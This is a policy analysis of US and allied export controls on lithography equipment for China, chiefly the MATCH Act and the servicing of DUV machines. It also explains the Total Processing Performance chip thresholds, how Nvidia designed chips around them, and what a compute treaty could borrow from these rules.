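The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) used ASML's history as a guide. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), it predicted that Chinese immersion DUV would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The first deliveries don't refute that, because five machines are not commercial scale, but they suggest the predicted date is too late.

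Chinese EUV machines are much further off. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt prototype light source from the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex that is three to five years from mass production. ASML's light source had to reach about 250 watts before customers could use EUV in volume, and the light source is only one part of the machine. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

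For the rest of this decade, China's AI chips will come mainly from DUV machines that ASML built. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (CNAS, 2025) cites an expert who says that ASML has to service these machines about every six months. CNAS expects that without this maintenance, China's DUV fleet would degrade significantly within a year.

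## How could controls be extended to older lithography machines?

ASML can still sell China immersion DUV machines accurate enough to make 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bill that the US Congress could pass in December 2026, would end those sales throughout China and require a licence for servicing machines already there. Ending sales alone would barely reduce Huawei's output for several years, because China already has far more immersion machines than it needs to make its AI chips. Withholding maintenance would work faster, though estimates of how long it would take range from one year to several.

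### The rules in force

ASML makes nearly all immersion DUV machines, and the Japanese company Nikon makes the rest. The United States makes none, but it has legal authority over ASML's machines because they contain American parts, including light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

Dutch and US rules classify lithography machines by two measurements. The first is the finest half-pitch a machine can print. Machines that reach 45 nm or less, including immersion machines, can be controlled. Dry DUV machines, which print through air, have a numerical aperture of at most about 0.93 and reach only 52 nm, so they fall outside this limit. The second measurement, which matters most for multipatterning, is overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of an earlier one.

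Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, which covers ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors. The next model down, the NXT:1980i, has an overlay of about 1.6 nm, just outside the threshold, but is still good enough to make 7 nm chips.

Washington closed part of this gap in October 2023 by claiming authority over some foreign immersion machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. The rule covered machines that had any American content and were going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, which for logic means 16 or 14 nm and below. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for the two ASML models in that range, the 1970i and the 1980i. Japan has required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including advanced immersion machines, since July 2023.

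Export rules for the 1970i and 1980i depend on the buyer. A Chinese factory making 28 nm chips for cars can get one, but a SMIC factory making 7 nm chips can't legally do so. The Next Web notes that ASML still sells immersion machines in China. This approach spares ordinary chipmakers, but because the same machine can make both kinds of chip, officials have to know what each factory does, and the machine has to stay where ASML installed it. In the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts calls the system a patchwork that Beijing easily bypasses with front companies.

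A countrywide control is simpler to enforce because officials need to establish only that the machine is going to China. But it also cuts off supply to factories that make car chips.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170. Ricketts and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate companion, S. 4281. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), combines the two approaches by banning certain machines everywhere in China and practically everything for certain factories.

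The countrywide ban covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which removes both the 1.5 nm and 2.4 nm overlay thresholds. It also covers some etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections HBM needs through its stacked dies. Officials can add any tool that no adversary country makes in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's. The ban exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and run.

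The bill's factory ban applies to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and every Chinese maker of chip tools. It also applies to their affiliates and joint-venture partners, and to any factory that one of them has ever owned. For these sites, the ban covers every item that the United States can bring under its export rules, not only immersion machines, so SMIC couldn't buy a dry DUV machine for a line making 90 nm chips.

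"Servicing" has an equally wide meaning, covering installation, calibration, repair, remote diagnosis, software updates, training, and advice on good maintenance practice. The original bill required officials to refuse licences for any of this at the listed factories. Its definition of a countrywide control also includes servicing, so immersion machines in other Chinese-owned factories would have lost maintenance too.

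The bill gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and US officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally failed to act, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's machines through the foreign direct product rule, which places an item made abroad under US law if American technology or software went into making it. The bill also covered anything with any controlled American content, and anything containing a chip presumably designed or made with American tools. Nearly every modern machine fits that description. Once an ally adopted matching controls, the United States could stop applying its rules to that country's machines, but it would have to resume within 60 days if the ally later weakened those controls.

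### What Congress changed

Allies and American technology companies objected to the bill within days. By mid-April the sponsors had scaled it back, but Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that it still included the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. Tom's Hardware reported that the sponsors had dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperature.

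Baumgartner then offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a full replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. It replaces the original's policy of denial for sales to the listed factories with a presumption of denial, which leaves officials some room to approve sales. Its operative clause on servicing requires a licence but does not require officials to refuse one. A later clause requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". Because that clause directly follows one about the presumption of denial, a court could read the presumption as either covering servicing or not.

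The substitute also puts more emphasis on components, and requires officials to consider whether DUV light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks (the plates that hold a wafer in place) should count as chokepoints in their own right. The committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

The bill made no further progress until 8 December, when its text appeared in the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill. *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadline for allies is back to 150 days. Servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories will need a licence, foreign-owned factories there are exempt, and the rules expire after five years.

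In Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the bill, said this version was softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. The House could vote within days. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill and put its chance of passing at 90 percent, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerdsma sees 90% chance of US MATCH Act* (2026).

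Most of the controls on American equipment already exist as regulations, but a statute would be harder for an administration to undo. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the bill Congress's first major attempt to write such controls into law. The bill's five-year expiry limits that advantage. If it became law this month, it would lapse in December 2031, several years before the mid-2030s, when the AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion machines to reach commercial scale. Regulations could continue after that, but only if the administration at the time wanted them.

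### How far could the controls go?

Governments have to decide which machines to cover, and whether to control only their sale or also their maintenance and parts. The table lists the main options.

| Option | Process nodes it reaches | What the installed machines can still do | Effect on chips for cars and appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| End new sales to advanced factories | Expansion at 14 nm and below | Everything they do now | Small |
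| End servicing and spare parts | Whatever the affected machines print, finest nodes first | Decline over one to several years | Small if limited to advanced factories, large if countrywide |
| Control subcomponents | Whatever future Chinese machines could print | Run normally unless the parts are also spares | Delays Chinese tools for older factories |
| End all immersion sales countrywide | Expansion from about 45 nm to 5 nm | Everything they do now | Stops growth at 28 and 40 nm |
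| Add dry DUV | Expansion from about 250 nm down | Everything they do now | Reaches most ordinary chips |

On AEI's figures, one immersion machine can print at most about 24,000 wafers a year at 7 nm. Huawei's 2026 chips require about 132,000 wafers on the assumptions used earlier, which six machines could print running nonstop, or twelve at half that pace. Sales of new immersion machines to Chinese buyers reached about 90 in 2024 alone.

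China's reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month would require more machines, about 100 running at half pace. If sales were banned, SMIC would have to take some of these from factories making other chips. That would be expensive, and unpopular with the people running those factories, but a government that ranks AI first could order it.

Advance notice also weakens a sales ban by giving buyers time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate, China would receive about 37 more immersion machines during a 150-day grace period, or about 59 during a 240-day one, if ASML could supply them. Samsung similarly rushed HBM shipments before the 2024 controls took effect. The MATCH Act requires officials who extend the deadline to describe what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

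**Restricting servicing and spare parts** is the only option that shrinks China's existing fleet. CNAS expects the machines to degrade seriously within a year. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, suggests Huawei's machines could become obsolete within a few years. The slower estimate looks safer, because owners can strip some machines to repair others, hoard parts, and hire former ASML engineers.

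Losing most of the fleet might not be enough, either. If China had 200 immersion machines and 180 failed, the remaining 20, running at half pace, could still print 240,000 advanced wafers a year, nearly twice what Huawei's 2026 chips require. This calculation overstates China's output in one respect, because the machines are likely to lose accuracy before they stop working. A machine whose overlay has drifted by a few nanometres may be useless for 7 nm layers but adequate for 28 nm ones, so a service ban should hurt production of AI chips before that of car chips.

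Withdrawing ASML's engineers also gives up a source of pressure. While the engineers visit every six months, the Dutch government can threaten to withdraw them. Once they leave, Chinese technicians have a strong incentive to learn the work, and the threat loses its force even if the engineers later return.

Controls on subcomponents such as lenses and light sources target the machines China hopes to build on its own. They could matter a good deal if the Financial Times is right that the leading Chinese immersion machine uses Zeiss lenses. Parts are harder to police than finished machines, because a laser or power supply fits in a crate and has other industrial uses, while a lithography machine is the size of a bus and its maker knows where it is. Many of the same parts also serve as spares, so a strict component rule amounts to a partial service ban.

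Extending controls to all immersion machines, with no overlay test, would make the rule much easier to apply because customs officers wouldn't need to measure anything. It would also affect many chips outside AI. Chipmakers adopted immersion at around 45 nm and rely on it at 28 nm, a generation common in car controllers, wireless chips and household electronics.

A sales ban would leave existing 28 nm lines running but stop them from expanding. The unsigned explainer *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* puts China's share of the world's chips at 28 nm and older at 31 percent in 2023 and perhaps 39 percent in 2027. It also cites a US government survey in which more than two thirds of companies had Chinese-made chips in their products. If a countrywide service ban reduced that supply, it would affect factories far outside China. Some of the bill's supporters would accept or even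 welcome this. Baumgartner's office complains about Chinese legacy chips in American weapons and infrastructure as well as AI.

**Dry DUV.** Dry machines matter more to a treaty with a low compute limit than to a race. They can print lines no closer than about 104 nm apart, or 52 nm with one round of double patterning. The tightest wiring on a 16 nm chip is about 64 nm apart, so in principle a factory could make chips of the V100's generation without an immersion machine. Intel used dry machines and double patterning for its 45 nm processors in 2007. Printing finer lines would take many more passes and very good overlay, and nobody who could buy an immersion machine would choose to do it. V100-class chips wouldn't let a country keep up with Nvidia, but six wafers of them would exceed the monitoring limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

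A countrywide ban that included dry machines would do great harm to ordinary industry and little to limit AI. Dry machines print the chips that manage power, read sensors and run washing machines, as well as the coarser layers of advanced chips. ASML sold 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), and if about 130 were immersion machines, more than half were dry. Older dry machines are also sold second-hand, and Chinese companies already build some of their own.

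### The objections

#### ASML's revenue

The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 percent of its total 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives up to $9 billion. An ASML executive told the Dutch parliament that the curbs could erode the company's technical lead, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* (2026).

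Morningstar also said that demand is so strong that ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere. ASML has said it can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028, so the near-term loss from machine sales is probably modest. ASML can't make up lost maintenance revenue the same way, because it can't move a service contract for a machine in Shanghai to a customer in Texas. The risk to revenue also grows if the chip boom ends while the ban is in force, because ASML would then want its Chinese customers back and they might have switched to Chinese machines.

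American toolmakers have more to lose from the wider provisions. According to the explainer, the three largest earned about $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, though not all of it came from tools or factories that the bill would cover.

#### Allied sovereignty

Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* that Sjoerdsma told Dutch MPs the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary given existing agreements and said Europe must decide its own economic future. Dutch ministers also deny that ASML's exports give China a technological advantage, but their position is hard to reconcile with SMIC's dependence on imported machines.

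American supporters answer that the current arrangement isn't neutral either. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in Baumgartner's press release that the United States has borne the costs of controls while foreign suppliers filled the gap. The April substitute adds a safeguard against this by specifying that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose on American companies controls that allies don't match in practice.

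The Dutch have some basis for suspecting that the policy has commercial motives. Its sponsors repeatedly cite American jobs and a level playing field for American companies, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has described US pressure as mostly economically motivated. Washington also weakened its case in January 2026, when it set terms for selling some American AI chips to China while asking allies to withhold the machines. The defence bill would partly remove that inconsistency by also ordering the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most powerful AI chips.

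In 2023 the United States claimed authority over ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, and a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing. The Dutch government might again prefer to write its own rule rather than have ASML follow an American one. In the longer run, though, each time the United States uses American parts as leverage, it gives European and Japanese companies a reason to design those parts out, which would remove the leverage.

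#### Chinese retaliation

China controls materials that the chip industry and many other industries need. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its export controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. According to the explainer, China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, and its antimony exports to the United States fell by about 97 percent. China suspended the bans under a trade truce in 2025 but could bring them back. The explainer also reports that Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off critical minerals.

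Supporters have no easy answer to this. They can point out that the dependence exists whether or not Congress passes the bill, and that Beijing could exploit it in any dispute. But new mines and refineries take years to build, while the bill gives allies 150 days. The damage would also fall largely on companies, such as carmakers, that gain nothing directly from keeping immersion machines out of China.

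#### Faster self-sufficiency

ASML has argued that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Figures in the explainer give this argument some support. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 13 percent of the equipment Chinese factories bought before the 2022 controls and about 35 percent in 2025. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing was subsidising toolmakers before 2022.

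The growth is also uneven. Chinese companies have done best in etching and deposition, where they have about 42 percent of the market according to the explainer, and lithography remains one of the main gaps. Money and guaranteed customers help less in lithography because it needs optics that only a few companies in the world can make. Still, Shanghai Aishengna needs customers for its first immersion machines who will tolerate faults while it fixes them. Factories have little reason to do that when they can buy a 1980i, but a countrywide ban would give them one.

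In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast claimed that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years. That overstates what a sales ban can do, because China already has a fleet of these machines. A delay is more realistic, and its value depends on how governments use it. If they believe that the next five years will decide who leads in AI, slower growth at SMIC could justify accepting a stronger Chinese lithography industry in the 2030s. If they want time to negotiate a lasting treaty, they should care more about that industry, because its strength will determine how much pressure they can apply later.

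### If China signs a treaty

Almost every weakness above comes from trying to limit a country that resists. If China joined a compute treaty, it would declare its immersion machines, including those from Shanghai Aishengna, which no foreign export control can reach. The other parties could check the imported machines against ASML's delivery records. Inspectors would then have a list of sites to inspect (how they could do that is a later question), and the United States, Taiwan and others would open their own lists in return.

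The parties could also regulate use instead of possession. A factory making car chips could keep its immersion machines, with full maintenance, on condition that it made no undeclared AI chips. That would remove most of the harm to ordinary industry, and so much of the reason for China to retaliate or for the Netherlands to object. It could also make wider coverage practical, since registering every dry DUV machine would be tedious but wouldn't stop factories from making chips for products such as washing machines.

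Withholding maintenance under the MATCH Act is a way to wear down China's factories, whereas a treaty would make continued service a benefit that China kept by complying. The other parties could suspend service after a serious violation. Because visits are six-monthly, a suspension would begin to hurt within months, and the parties could reverse it. This works only while China still needs ASML, so governments that cut off all service before negotiating would have less to offer.

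New sales are harder to settle. China would probably ask for them in return for signing, but they add to MIRI's worry that a state could build up a chip industry under the treaty and then withdraw. One compromise would let China replace immersion machines one for one, with Chinese-made machines counted toward the same fixed total.

The MATCH Act could hinder such a bargain. Both April texts let officials lift controls for "allied supplier" countries that adopt matching rules, but they exclude China from that category by name and contain no procedure for relaxing the controls if China accepts limits of its own. A president who had promised Beijing spare parts or replacement machines would need Congress to amend the law or have to wait for it to expire. The substitute's presumption of denial would at least allow the Commerce Department to approve individual licences, which the original bill's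 policy of denial did not.

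## How is a chip's throughput measured in law, and how have chipmakers responded?

A rule can also cover any chip that computes fast enough, whatever lithography machine was used to make it. The United States has limited chip exports this way since October 2022, and Nvidia has twice responded with chips for China that stayed just under the limits. In 2022 it slowed the links between chips and kept arithmetic at full speed. After the limits changed in 2023, it reduced arithmetic speed and kept the fast links and memory. The formula for throughput has held up well, but the tests that officials attached to it caused problems, as did what they left unmeasured.

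### Total Processing Performance, step by step

The US measures a chip's throughput by Total Processing Performance (TPP). For each processing unit, this is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length. The results are then added up for all processing units on the chip. The current definition appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules.

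The H100's rate follows from its hardware. The chip has 132 active processor blocks. Each completes 2,048 steps on 16-bit numbers per tick of the clock, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

132 × 2,048 × 1.83 billion ≈ 495 trillion steps per second

Doubling that gives the 990 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's datasheet, and multiplying by 16 bits gives the TPP of 15,840.

The measure includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate, and 1,980 × 8 is again 15,840. A limit on operations alone would have to be set for one format, and chipmakers could then optimise for another. The bureau's main threshold of 4,800 is equivalent to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

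Some newer chips more than double their speed when the bit length is halved. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 40,000, but about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000. The rule uses the highest value, so the chip's TPP is 60,000. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the rule uses the longer one, so a designer can't lower the score by shortening only one of them.

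The rule leaves out "sparse" operations. Recent Nvidia chips can skip multiplications by zero if a developer has first set two of every four numbers in the model to zero. Datasheet speeds often include the skipped multiplications, and counting them would double the H100's TPP to 31,680. Leaving them out seems right, because the chip doesn't perform them and many models don't have the required pattern of zeros.

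The first version of the measure, in 2022, counted "operations" of almost any kind, including bit manipulation, and companies complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for the word. It also used the longest input or output as the bit length. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total of the products in 32 bits, so a literal reading would have doubled many scores. The 2023 revision specified multiply-accumulate steps and based the bit length only on the inputs to the multiplication.

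### October 2022: throughput combined with link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip of the time, scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had 600 GB/s links, so it slightly exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second.

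The link test made some sense, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave them idle. But the rule applied only to chips that met both tests, so a chip that failed either one was not covered.

Nvidia introduced the A800 within about a month. It had the A100's arithmetic speed, but its links were cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links than the H100's 900 GB/s.

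| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3.35 | 19.5 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 3.35 | 19.5 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 4.8 | 19.5 |

Slower links made training harder, but good engineers could work around them. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software that kept the chips computing while data moved between them. The model's size and the amount of training data imply that the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the level above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training.

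### October 2023: performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. According to CSET, Nvidia had designed its China chips around the link test. One of the bureau's replies to public comments states that the test remains, but the list of controlled chips does not include it.

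That change brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Officials quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* credited a new density threshold instead, but both chips score above 4,800, so the rule would have covered them without the density threshold.

The density threshold was meant to block a different workaround. As SemiAnalysis explained, a designer could build an AI supercomputer by using fast links to join chips that each stay below the throughput limit. A limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, makes this harder because cutting a chip into smaller pieces doesn't change its density.

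Suppose Nvidia divided the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,960, under the 4,800 threshold, and an area of 203.5 mm² instead of 814. Four linked together could do roughly the work of one H100. But each would have the same density as the H100, 19.5 (3,960 ÷ 203.5), and the rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Dividing the design into ten would avoid the licence requirement, since each chip would have a TPP of only 1,584, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

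For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 limits work as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
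| Anything lower | | None under these limits |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt if their total processing performance is below 4,800. Above that, they can ship after the exporter notifies the government.

The limits allow a fairly fast chip but make it wasteful. A data-centre chip could score just under 4,800 and avoid even the notice requirement if its performance density were below 1.6. That chip would need more than 3,000 mm² of silicon, nearly as much as four H100s, and would do less than a third of one H100's arithmetic.

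### The H20 and the problem of memory

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. It used a cut-down version of the H100's die, and because the rule counts a die's whole area even if parts of it are switched off, its density was 2.9, under the 3.2 limit. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice. Two smaller chips that Nvidia prepared for China were also close to the limits, the L20 with a density of about 3.14 and the L2 with a TPP of about 1,544. Academic chip designers have also studied the subject, for example in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025).

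The 2023 rule limited training fairly well. Matching one H100's TPP takes 6.7 H20s, which means 6.7 times as much advanced silicon and nearly four times as much electricity. The rule did less to limit running a finished model. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it can generate text faster on some workloads despite its much lower TPP.

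The bureau had started to control memory by then. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its list, with a limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. But as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out, this limit doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor. A Chinese company that couldn't freely buy HBM stacks could still buy an H20 with the stacks already attached.

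Officials then restricted the H20 by letter. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government had told it on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence for China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth, or a combination of the two. This made link speed a criterion again, eighteen months after the bureau had dropped it, this time without a published formula. But Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce.

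### January 2026: a ceiling for negotiable sales

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory. The think tank IFP put its TPP at almost ten times the control threshold, using the 1,600 line. Its TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 line, which applies at any density.

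The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January. It left the 2023 thresholds in place, so an H200 still needs a licence. Officials previously presumed they would deny applications for such chips, but they now decide case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. At about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 GB/s, it is so close to the limits that officials seem to have drawn them around products they had already decided to allow. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

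This was the first chip rule to set a numerical limit on the memory bandwidth of a complete AI processor. The definition covers both HBM in the package and ordinary memory outside it. But bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its links to other hardware can count as link bandwidth instead, which exporters only have to report, not keep below a limit.

Another condition would make it difficult to design a special chip for China to exploit this. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of the units the company has shipped to American customers. A chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, so the A800 strategy no longer works for licences of this kind. The allowance for a popular chip could be large. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, which in H100-equivalents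 is more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, disclose certain remote users, and have an outside laboratory check samples from each shipment.

A Chinese company that rents H100s in a Malaysian data centre never imports them, so a limit on exports to China doesn't apply. The latest change, an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned operators.

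### A manufacturing test inside the throughput rule

Performance density depends partly on the manufacturing process, because the bureau's definition of die area includes only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors. In an older, planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, beneath the gate that switches it. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it, which controls the current better at small sizes. Most of the industry switched to fins at 16 or 14 nm, so 28 nm chips are generally planar.

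The restriction probably exists to stop designers from lowering a chip's density by adding idle silicon. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 500 mm² has a density of 8 and needs a licence. If any silicon counted, its designer could add 2,100 mm² of cheap, idle dies from an old factory, bring the density down to 1.5, and export the chip without a licence. Under the actual rule, those dies don't count, so the density stays at 8.

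An entirely planar chip has no countable area under this definition, so its performance density is TPP divided by zero, which is undefined. Read literally, the density tests then can't apply, and the chip is free of these limits until its TPP reaches 4,800. An official could argue instead that the chip's density is infinite and that it needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600. The first reading seems more natural, since an undefined number can't be "5.92 or more", but the text is ambiguous.

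Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip from 2015, illustrates when the definition of die area matters. Google made it on a 28 nm process, with a die of at most 331 mm², and it performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP was therefore 736, far below any US limit. Scaled up to 800 mm², the same design would have a TPP of about 1,780. Even if its area counted, its density would be about 2.2, so it would still fall outside the controls. Two such dies in one package would have a TPP of about 3,560. If their area counted, the density would again be 2.2, and the exporter would have to notify the bureau. Under the literal reading, the exporter would have to do nothing because the dies are planar.

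This gap matters little for American export policy, because nobody with access to better chips would choose these. It would matter more in a treaty with a low limit on total computing power. About 345 of Google's 2015 chips would reach the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require monitoring. They would be poor at training, because Google built them to run finished models and gave them slow memory, but a newer 28 nm design could avoid those faults.

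A second manufacturing test applies to contract factories. A factory sees the layout of a customer's chip but doesn't necessarily know how fast the finished product will run. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip that needs a licence. An approved or authorised designer can rebut this presumption by vouching for the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can rebut it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises in later years for chips without HBM.

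Transistor count is a stand-in for throughput that a factory can estimate by multiplying the die's area by the density of the process. On SMIC's N+3 process, 30 billion transistors take up about 265 mm², so an Ascend 950 with two 400 mm² dies would have far more than that number. On the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to, 30 billion transistors fit into about 134 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways designers without approval can rebut the presumption. Planar chips at 28 nm also fall outside this presumption.

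### What a treaty could copy, and what it would have to change

The TPP formula itself is worth copying, and MIRI's draft already uses it. Two governments that distrust each other can calculate the figure from a chip's design without agreeing on a benchmark program or on what "7 nm" means. The figure is hard to understate because the formula uses the bit length of the longer input and the highest-scoring format, and hard to inflate because it leaves out the sparse operations that raise datasheet figures.

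MIRI's draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent both as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and as a TPP of 15,840, which give different counts for chips that are unusually fast at 4 bits. Blackwell Ultra counts as about 2.5 H100s by its 16-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP, so five of them would be below the limit of 16 by 16-bit speed but above it by TPP. The draft adds up TPP when it defines a covered cluster, so the stricter TPP figure should prevail, but a treaty ought to have only one definition. Using TPP would overstate how much these chips help with training, which mostly relies on numbers longer than 4 bits, but that seems better than letting a government choose whichever figure suits it.

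A treaty also couldn't rely on manufacturers' advertised speeds. US law assumes that a chip's speed is the highest figure its manufacturer claims, which works when companies advertise to customers and face penalties for lying to regulators. A state that makes chips for its own data centres doesn't need to advertise them. The treaty could instead define TPP from the number of arithmetic units, the steps each completes per tick, and the maximum clock speed, as in the H100 calculation above. It would also have to specify when switched-off units count. It could reasonably exclude units that the factory has permanently disabled, but it should fully count any that a software update can switch back on.

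A treaty that adds up all the chips in a cluster could drop the performance density test. Export officials need the test because they judge chips one model at a time and would otherwise miss an H100 divided into four smaller chips. The treaty would count those four chips as one H100 anyway. The test also exempts chips that the treaty needs to cover. Nvidia's V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so the US thresholds don't cover it, yet 127 V100s exceed MIRI's monitoring limit. Dropping the test would also remove the problem of planar chips.

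US law has a precedent for counting the combined throughput of the chips shipped to a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), now defunct, would have let companies ship each eligible customer up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year under a simplified procedure. That equals about 1,700 H100s or a larger number of weaker chips.

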